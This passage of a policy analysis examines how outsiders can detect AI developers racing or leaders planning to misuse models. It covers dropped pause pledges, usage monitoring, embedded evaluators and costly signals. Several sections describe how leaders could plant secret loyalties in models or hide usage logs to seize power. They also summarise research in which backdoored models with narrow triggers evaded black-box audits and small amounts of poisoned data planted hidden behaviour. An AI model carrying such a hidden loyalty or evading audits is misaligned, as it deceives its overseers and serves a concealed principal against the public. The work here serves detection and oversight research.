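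An outside assessment reduces these problems but does not remove them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but he conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His explanation is plausible, but a racing company would give the same one, so the redactions barely change the probability that Anthropic is racing. The access Anthropic gave METR is slightly better evidence of good faith, because METR was free to publish conclusions that the company might not like.

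### A dropped pledge to pause

A developer that weakens its safety policy may want the freedom to race. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

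A critic could say Anthropic was racing almost by definition, because it gave up a safeguard in response to where its rivals stood. The criticism is stronger because within six months Claude was leading a quarter of the company's AI research, and METR later found that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic argued in June that a developer which paused alone would only change who was in the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It proposed a verifiable system instead, under which developers in several countries could slow down or pause together. Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports, so Anthropic can reply that it replaced a promise it might not have been able to keep with something outsiders can read.

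This reasoning explains why Anthropic would continue when its rivals are close behind, but it doesn't contradict the critic, because a company that races reluctantly is still racing and every competitor can give the same excuse. The stated reason matters more for predicting what Anthropic would do if the others agreed to slow down. If the reason is sincere, the company should accept inspection and slow down with them. If it is a pretext, Anthropic will probably find something wrong with every proposal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because the call committed Anthropic to little unless others joined in.

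Anthropic's public removal of the pledge is an even weaker indicator of hidden racing, because it disclosed part of the company's plan. A company that secretly planned to break its promise would do better to leave it in the policy. Anyone looking for concealment should compare what a developer says publicly with what it says privately.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed that figure. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),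 METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, and also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public wording was more reassuring than the private evidence justified, but this does little to show deliberate concealment. The private version also described its estimate as more likely too high than too low, and Anthropic gave that version to METR. A difference between the two versions that lasted for months and that the company tried to hide from its reviewers would be more worrying.

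### Departures of safety staff

Safety researchers may leave because managers ignore them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation shows that someone with inside experience was alarmed. But he accused AI companies in general, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic had dropped a particular safeguard.

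People also leave for better pay or because they are tired, and departures tend to look more coordinated than they are. If a safety team of 100 normally loses 15 people a year and they leave independently, three or more will resign in the same month about one month in eight. A watcher should compare the rate with that of other teams at the company and find out what the departing staff worked on. Four resignations in the week before a release are a stronger warning sign if those were the four people who could veto it.

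### How leaders could misuse their own models

The indicators described so far would be little help in detecting a chief executive who wanted power for himself. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how such a plan might work. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them could refuse. An AI system that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

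Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could plant a secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces and the civil service later use. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the models best at cyber attack, weapons development and planning. These routes can combine, for example if a developer's leaders use their exclusive model to help a politician who has promised them favours.

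As far as anyone knows, no developer's leader has attempted such a coup, so the indicators have to be inferred from what each route would require. Open loyalty would be easy to detect, since the system's instructions would name the person it obeys. The other two routes need secrecy, which leaves four possible indicators.

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
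| A few people have exclusive access to the strongest model | The developer is limiting a dangerous model during testing | The group consists of the leader's associates and excludes the security and testing staff |
| Leaders bypass the usual approvals | An emergency, or careless management | They do it repeatedly for one project and never record the reason afterwards |
| Usage logs are missing | A technical fault, or protection of legal advice | The gaps follow one person's sessions |
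| A model favours a hidden principal, meaning a person or group it secretly serves | Bias in the training data, or a prompt that invites flattery | It favours one person and not others in the same position, and training records have been altered |

Exclusive access is the most ambiguous of the four indicators. Delaney and colleagues note that developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safety filters of the public versions. Researchers need these to measure how dangerous a model could be, and a leader planning an attack would want them too. Blocking all access to them would end legitimate testing. A better safeguard would be to record who uses them and for what, and to give the record to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

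Missing logs can be strong evidence, but only if the failures are independent. If logging fails at random in 1 percent of sessions, the chance that it fails in three particular sessions is one in a million. But if all three sessions were on a director's account that the company's lawyers had exempted from logging, the logs will be missing for the same reason. The analyst should look for such an exemption before treating the gap as evidence and, if there is one, ask who approved it.

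### How far audits can find a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty would be the most damning of the four indicators, but auditors are not yet good at finding one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when those users already held certain extreme views. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The three main test models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most about 1 in 40 similar conversations that were not meant to trigger it.

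Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty through conversation alone, which is known as a black-box audit. When the auditor did not know whom the models served, five kinds of questioning produced 3,150 answers from seven loyal models, and none revealed the loyalty, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Ordinary models also passed the audit. A clean result was therefore equally likely from a loyal model and an ordinary one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a developer that published such a result would have given no evidence about whether its model was loyal to somebody.

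Knowing the principal made the loyalty easier to detect. Direct questions about the politician exposed it in 10 to 17 percent of the answers from the three main models, but in 3 percent or fewer where the loyal examples were a small part of the training data. This is useful when a company's leaders are suspected, because there are few likely principals. An auditor could ask about each founder and director in turn, and about uninvolved people for comparison.

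The comparison with the untrained model matters because a model with no hidden loyalty can still appear to have one. In one test, an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger found behaviour that looked loyal to the politician in 40 percent of its conversations with the smallest trained model, and in 70 percent with the same model before that training. An auditor unable to make this comparison could have accused an innocent developer.

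Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. The model picked out the planted examples even when they were a small fraction of the data, although it became less precise. But leaders who plant a loyalty may also control which data the auditor receives.

Random samples can also miss a very small amount of planted data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. If an insider put 250 documents like these among 100 million others, a random sample of 100 would include one of them in about one of every 4,000 audits. Auditors would need to screen the whole set and have proof that it was the set the developer used.

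All these results come from small models with a crude loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and intelligence to secretly serve someone's interests across many situations, but may soon acquire them. Such a loyalty could be harder to find because it would not depend on a fixed trigger. Their four defences are secure infrastructure with tamper-proof logs, data audits, model audits, and monitoring of models in use, and they judge all four significantly underdeveloped. For now, an investigator who suspects a developer's leaders will probably learn more from the records of who changed the model than from questioning the model.

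### What the law makes developers report

The law gives regulators some of these records, but far from all of them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Delaney and colleagues say has substantially the same text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only its signatories, though other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

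Under SB 53, large developers must publish a plan that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must review their safeguards before using a new model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

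The EU's AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use, but the Code's definition of use includes a developer's use of its own model. Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, protect it against insiders, and tell the European AI Office how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

| Indicator | What the duties make visible | What can stay hidden |
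|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | The developer's stated method for judging its safeguards | Which tests managers dropped, and why |
| Gap between internal and public models | Risk summaries for officials | The size of the gap, from the public |
| Research handed to AI | Signatories' descriptions of how they use models to build others | The share of research that AI leads, and how much faster it makes the work |
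| Weakened policy | In California, the new plan and the reasons for a major change | Whether staff follow the plan |
| Departures of safety staff | Nothing specific | The number of departures and the reasons |
| Exclusive access, bypassed approvals and missing logs | Signatories' general security measures | What particular leaders did with a model |
| Secret loyalties | Nothing specific | Whom the model serves |

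The duties are more useful for detecting racing than for detecting a leader's plan to seize power. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of mass casualties or very costly damage from a few causes, such as biological weapons, crimes that a model commits on its own, or a model that escapes control. A leader could use AI to gain political control without causing harm of this kind. To fill part of this gap, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors them, and how often it finds security violations. They recommend putting this information in a confidential annex because publishing it could help a malicious insider. The managers who compile it could be the ones planning misuse, so someone independent would need to be able to check it.

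SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a developer that spends billions on chips. Such a developer could easily afford the fine for a false report, so regulators should treat a reassuring report as an unverified claim until they have seen the underlying records.

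## Direct evidence of purpose from insiders, communications and usage records

The most useful of those records are those where someone states a purpose. A list of completed tests may show that a developer dropped two tests, but a manager's message may also show why.

Plans and orders distinguish states that are racing from states with commercial aims much better than data centres do, because whoever writes them has to tell other people what to do and usually explains the purpose. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram that revealed German intentions they could not have discovered by counting warships. Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, with help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

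The British had taken the telegram from a cable that carried American diplomatic messages, and they didn't want Washington to know they were reading those. So they obtained a second copy in Mexico City, which gave them a cover story for how they got it. Many Americans still thought the telegram was a forgery until Zimmermann himself confirmed in March that he had sent it, and few watchers can count on that kind of confirmation.

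### What a report is worth if the source may be lying

In an earlier example, 30 percent of racing states and 3 percent of commercial ones issued a secret order to skip safety testing, so a confirmed order had a likelihood ratio of 10. Usually the watcher has only a source's word that the order exists. Suppose the source reports an order half the time when there is one and 5 percent of the time when there isn't, by mistake or for money. The report has a likelihood ratio of only 2.9, so it raises a 10 percent suspicion to 24 percent, while a confirmed order would raise it to 53 percent.

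If false reports become twice as common, the ratio falls to about 2. It rises to about 4.8 if a second, equally reliable source with separate access describes the same order. Two sources who heard the same rumour provide no more evidence than one, so analysts need to know how each source learned of the order.

Governments often can't share even a good report, because doing so could expose the source. If only four officials saw an order and its text appears in a newspaper, the state that issued it has only four people to investigate. The government that obtained the order can give its allies the conclusion without the evidence, but then they have to take it on trust. Where possible, it is better to use the report to direct other kinds of collection. If a spy names the town where a secret data centre stands, the government he reports to can photograph the site and publish the photograph. A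 photograph can confirm that the building exists but not why it was built, so it can't replace an order as evidence of purpose.

A treaty body would find this even harder, because the accused member would demand to see the evidence, and the member that supplied it might have invented it to damage a rival.

### Spies and intercepted messages

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, presents his own views, not the agency's.

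The first is economic. AI makes satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap to collect and analyse, so every government will have them and none will gain an advantage. Mulligan compares this to horse betting, where statistics made some gamblers rich in the 1980s. Now all serious bettors use statistics, and the extra profit increasingly comes from judgements that the statistics leave out.

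His second reason is that AI can flood the other channels with fakes. Suppose a state's security service generates ten fake phone calls for every important one its officials make. An eavesdropper who can't tell them apart will be listening to a real call one time in eleven. A human source who knows which calls took place makes the recordings useful again, even if the source doesn't know what was said.

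Third, if AI makes electronic messages easier to forge or decrypt, old methods such as leaving a package in an agreed place become more attractive to spies.

The second reason is the most persuasive for anyone trying to discover intent. The first shows only that human sources will be worth more relative to satellites, and Mulligan accepts that this could be true even if the number of human sources falls. A government might value its one source in a rival's AI project more than ever and still learn less than it does today.

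Mulligan's own article gives good reasons to expect that. Cameras with facial recognition can follow an intelligence officer around a city, and investigators can check the recordings weeks later to see who visited the same spot. AI also helps people who fabricate intelligence for money. They used to need a good memory and some talent for storytelling, but a language model on a private computer can now supply a plausible fictional ministry, its staff and a steady stream of secrets, with photographs.

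Mulligan doubts that an ordinary intelligence officer would recognise the value of a source's remark about chipmaking equipment, and recommends basic AI training for all officers. He also thinks AI researchers may have unusual motives for talking. Some are uneasy about their work, and might be moved less by an appeal to help America win than by the argument that America would develop AI more carefully.

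Intercepted messages don't depend on an informant's memory or need for money, but analysts still have to decide who is speaking and with what authority. "We must get there before the Americans" is evidence about the state if it is an instruction from a minister, but the same words from a junior engineer trying to sound important are mostly evidence about that person.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate both espionage and protected channels for whistleblowers as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdle prevents governments from using them. Even so, somebody with access has to be willing to talk, and that has always been a bigger obstacle than technology.

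### Whistleblowers and the law

Employees of a developer already have the access that a spy would take years to acquire. Whether any of them reports a hidden plan depends partly on how many know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting the plan in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent if 50 people know, but about 10 percent if five do. Replacing staff with AI could therefore make a plan easier to keep secret, because fewer people would need to know about it.

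Companies have set up their own reporting channels. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation and acknowledges that employees may go to government agencies. Since April 2024, staff have also had a 24-hour anonymous line. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, compared leading AI companies and called OpenAI's public commitment the most comprehensive. At that time, Anthropic had a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

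An internal channel is good for reporting a careless team leader but less suitable for reporting the chief executive. At OpenAI, for example, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security staff who handle the reports all work for him.

California's SB 53, which also imposes reporting duties on developers, partly addresses this problem. It protects certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

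The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices strange payments for computing has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. Racing often breaks no law, so an engineer who reveals that managers shortened the tests to beat a competitor may have little protection, even if the public needed to know.

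### Interviews by inspectors

Inspectors can question staff without waiting for someone to volunteer information. They can ask several people separately who cancelled a test, when, and what reason that person gave, then compare the answers with the computing records. METR took a similar approach in a voluntary review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, drawing on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying how the company trained the model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

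How much interviews reveal depends heavily on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose ten of a company's 200 researchers know that managers dropped a test. Inspectors who interview 20 researchers at random have about a two in three chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the managers choose the 20, the chance may be zero, in which case inspectors learn nothing from 20 reassuring interviews.

People may also be too frightened to speak. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country. The first people they asked would talk only with an Iraqi official present. A scientist in a dictatorship has good reason to want a witness to what he told foreigners, even when there is nothing to hide. Investigators later found that Iraq had no stocks of the weapons the inspectors were looking for, although the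 refusals had looked like guilt.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Interviewers do better when they know something about the company. This is one argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. Another is that they can examine a model before it is finished. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the London-based testing group Apollo Research, argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

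In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" to his company. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the early negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

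Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part. The terms differ in ways that matter for understanding the managers' intentions.

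| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
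| Publication | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The entries on Slack and on approved staff come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In it, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

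Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This may do little harm to findings about a model, because Apollo can run its own tests, but it seriously restricts findings about intent, for which a conversation may be the only evidence. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. One refusal could be a lawyer's caution, but several on the same subject would deserve attention.

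Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme and still say clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he is right. Anthropic has come closer to what it promised, at least with METR. Its other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of its three access tiers need its approval to publish. The first evaluator it named was Faculty, owned by Accenture, which Anthropic pays for the work and which already had a commercial partnership with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues against such ties.

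OpenAI's relations with its own staff may matter as much as the contracts. While it was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are less likely to tell assessors what they know, even if the contract allows it. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom a protected employee may report.

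Neither company invited its evaluators to investigate its leaders. A team at Anthropic with access to risk assessments could well notice that managers had dropped a test, which is evidence of racing. It would be less likely to discover a chief executive's plan to use a model for his own purposes, because he would be unlikely to discuss it with the risk team and the evaluators cannot see the lawyers' correspondence. Barnett and colleagues compare in-house auditors to compliance monitors inside banks, and judge that making them work in practice would take significant effort.

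### What users reveal by what they ask

Developers have another kind of direct evidence in the requests people type into their models. Someone planning an attack may hide it from colleagues and family but still has to describe part of it to an AI system to get its help.

A single request seldom shows whether a user intends harm, but a pattern of use over time can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of attackers and 40 percent of honest security testers ask for help with a program that scans a network. The likelihood ratio for that request is 1.5. Suppose also that, over a month, 30 percent of attackers' accounts and 0.1 percent of testers' accounts break into organisations in several countries and sort the stolen files by their value to a government. The likelihood ratio for that pattern is 300.

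Developers can also compare what users say about themselves with what they do. An honest security tester has the owner's permission, stays within the agreed systems and reports flaws to the owner. If a user claims to be a tester but copies the owner's email and never writes a report, those actions are evidence that the user stole the email and lied about being a tester.

A group of accounts may reveal misuse that is not visible in any one of them. Investigators can connect accounts through shared payment details, working hours or identical wording. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, over 3,500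 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

No single person works like that, but a reseller with thousands of customers might, so the content of the questions matters as well as their number. Alibaba did not immediately comment. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company wanted to improve its own models by copying a competitor's. The traffic doesn't show whether anyone in the government asked the company to do this.

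### Cases linked to states

The best-known case is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it finds abusing AI. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing it. The operators had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operators had lied to Claude about who they were, and many of the individual tasks looked like routine technical work.

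Anthropic inferred espionage from the group's choice of targets and its search for valuable information. This inference is easy to accept because the records showed the theft itself. Anthropic also judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it kept most of its evidence for this private, so outsiders have to trust its judgement or wait for a government to confirm it.

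Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One actor in China used Claude to develop software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* reports that during the project the actor changed a simulation to include 12 targets in Taiwan, among them Patriot missile batteries, air bases and a command bunker. Account information linked the actor to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and objected to smears.

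The named targets leave little doubt about the software's military purpose, because they include bunkers, which an air traffic researcher would not need. But the simulation is weak evidence that Beijing intends to attack Taiwan, for the same reason that the Chinese military's purchase requests are. It also isn't clear whether a general ordered the work or a researcher wanted a realistic example.

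Anthropic worded another attribution more cautiously. It found a group using AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, including fake messages and the takeover of WhatsApp accounts. Anthropic described the group's methods as "consistent with" those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The phrase means that Midnight Blizzard might well have behaved this way, which is only half of a likelihood ratio. The other half is how often other groups behave this way, and a competent rival could copy Midnight Blizzard's methods.

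In one case from OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, the user's request described the intended use. A user whom the company suspected of links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a surveillance system. The system would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. This would be misuse as defined here, since the purpose was repression. But a proposal is an early step, and many are never carried out.

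In all these cases the developer judged up to three things: what the user was doing, who the user was, and whether a state was behind it. Confidence usually falls from one to the next. A threat report would be easier to use if it gave a confidence level for each judgement, as the American intelligence agencies did in their 2007 assessment of Iran.

### What usage records miss and what they cost

Usage records don't cover models that people run privately, and the best freely available models are only months behind the leading commercial ones. A state with its own developers doesn't need to rent an American model for its most secret work. The people Anthropic and OpenAI catch may therefore be the less careful ones, or those whose work wasn't secret enough to be worth hiding.

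Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Except for one case of distillation, none of the misuse it described involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This could be because the safeguards on those models work well, because few of the suspects had access to them, or because misuse went undetected.

Much of what remains is ambiguous even when an investigator can read the full text. For example, a company defending its network and a thief attacking it both want to know where the flaws are. The report's Yemeni case was clearer, because a group there asked for help with a ballistic missile that could travel more than 2,000 kilometres. Even so, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

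Monitoring also exposes the private lives of people who have done nothing wrong. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and quarrels with their employers, and because hostile users are rare, most of the accounts that a broad search flags will belong to innocent people. Developers can limit the harm by having software do the first search, letting people read only what it flags, deleting the rest on a fixed schedule, and recording who opened which conversation. Even with these measures, a government could demand the records for its own purposes, such as finding dissidents rather than spies.

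### Lie detection

All this evidence would matter less if an inspector could ask a minister, "Do you know of any training run above the treaty limit?" and tell whether the answer was honest. Reliable lie detection would also expose sources who invent information and let innocent leaders clear themselves.

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people without aids distinguished lies from truth only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Polygraphs, which record breathing, pulse and sweating, do better than chance in investigations of a specific event. But the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that they were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees for security. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

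AI might improve on this by analysing small movements of the face, eyes and head. Mulligan cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues whose model distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in the laboratory, and adds that it would surely do worse in the field. If it were 98 percent accurate for both groups, a failed test would have a likelihood ratio of 49, meaning that liars would be 49 times as likely to fail as truthful people. At 80 percent the ratio would be 4, which is useful as a lead but far too weak to support an accusation. Laboratory volunteers usually have little to lose. A minister has years of practice at appearing sincere, and his security service could train him against a copy of the detector.

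Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether people believe what they say. A leader can arrange not to know about a secret project, and a spokesman who unknowingly repeats someone else's lie will pass the test.

Reliable lie detectors could be seriously abused. Would-be dictators have always had to worry that their officers might secretly disagree with them, and a reliable test of loyalty would remove that worry. A company could use one to ask every employee each month whether they had spoken to a regulator. American law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff since 1988, but it doesn't protect people in a dictatorship.

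For now, a warning system should not depend on any of these devices. Researchers could learn more by testing them on experienced negotiators who have a real reason to deceive, in cases where someone else already knows the truth. If a device did well in those tests, states could agree to use it on consenting senior officials, with a short list of questions set in advance, and to forbid using it to test anyone's opinions.

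## What the watched party can do to show its intent

Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a chief executive who says "we are not racing" is honest. To be believed, an honest executive can do something that would require too great a sacrifice from a dishonest one. This is called a *costly signal*, and it is informative only if honest actors are willing to send it and hostile ones mostly aren't.

A signal's credibility depends on how much a hostile actor would lose by sending it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal can be credible even if an honest sender loses nothing by sending it. For example, a developer that ran all its safety tests loses little by giving a regulator the complete records, but one that skipped half of them would be handing over evidence against itself. By contrast, a gift of $1 billion to safety research costs both developers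 the same.

If, to use invented figures, 60 percent of developers that aren't racing would hand over the records and 10 percent of those that are racing would, the likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 60, or about 0.17. Handing over the records then lowers a 30 percent suspicion of racing to about 7 percent. If 20 percent of both groups would make the gift, making it leaves the suspicion at 30 percent, regardless of the amount.

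### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study for CSET. They used a classification from political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts costs by when the actor incurs them and whether their size depends on what the actor does afterwards. The examples below are based on CSET's.

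| Kind | When the actor pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Accounting for the chips in a data centre year after year |
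| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Designing models that people can interpret more easily |

The last example works because an interpretable model should be cheaper to test. A developer that tests it carefully recovers some of the extra design cost, while one that skips the tests does not.

One act can combine several kinds of cost. Building a testing facility is a sunk cost, staffing it is an installment cost, and announcing it ties the developer's hands. Installments can stop, so a watcher has to keep checking that the developer is still paying them.

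As a commercial example, Imbrie and his co-authors cite Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They count the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an installment cost. Their interpretation is reasonable, but an outsider would struggle to tell a company holding back a finished product from one that hasn't finished it.

In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for all four kinds, but a cost of 2 did so only if it was reducible. Developers that can't bear a large cost might therefore do best with a reducible one. But the participants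 judged threats between imaginary countries, and Yoder argues that reassuring others is harder than making a threat credible.

One reason is that voters may punish a leader for backing down from a threat but often don't mind if the leader breaks a promise to a rival. Another is that an honest state that limits its military AI to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others.

### When the actor becomes much stronger

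In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case in which the United States is about to build AI that would let it threaten other states' survival without fear of retaliation. They are not sure such AI is possible, but a rival might attack first if it thought the United States was about to build it. The United States would therefore want to show that it would not use its advantage, but two problems would make this difficult.

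The first is *power shift*, in which a decisive lead makes today's penalties trivial. Suppose a government would lose 50, in trade and reputation, by breaking a promise not to attack. If it would gain 30 by attacking, even a hostile government keeps its word, because attacking would leave it 20 worse off. If a decisive lead raises the gain to 500, it attacks and ends up 450 better off. The penalty may also shrink, because a dominant state needs others' goodwill less.

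A penalty large enough to make a government keep its word doesn't reveal what that government wants. In Patell and Guest's basic model, hostile and peaceful governments both accept the penalty and keep their word. The watcher can predict good behaviour only while the gain from attacking stays below 50.

Sunk costs are even less effective here. Suppose the rival will attack unless it sees a signal, and the war would cost the United States 100. A peaceful American government would pay up to 100 to avoid it. A hostile one would pay up to 600, because it would both avoid the war and keep its chance to gain 500 later. A signal costly enough to deter the hostile government would therefore cost far more than the peaceful one would pay.

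The other problem is *type shift*, in which the actor's aims change once it has power. Suppose war now would do the rival 100 units of harm and American domination would do it 1,000. If the rival sees more than a 10 percent chance that a peaceful American government will later turn hostile, it expects more harm from waiting than from war. Even perfect proof of the government's present aims would then not reassure the rival.

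Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible in practice because real rivals are uncertain about all of this. Suppose a rival sees a 30 percent chance of each of three things: that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States would then get one, and that it would use the lead to attack. The rival then puts the chance of such an attack at 2.7 percent, well below the 10 percent at which war becomes its better choice. Modest signals might be enough to keep the figure below 10 percent. But they can lower only the third probability, and American officials raise the first two when they boast that a decisive lead is near.

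Companies have the same two problems on a smaller scale. A developer with a narrow lead may value its reputation more than the time it could save by dropping a test, but it may care much less about its reputation once its models can do most of its research. Its chief executive or owners can also change.

### Removing the option to attack

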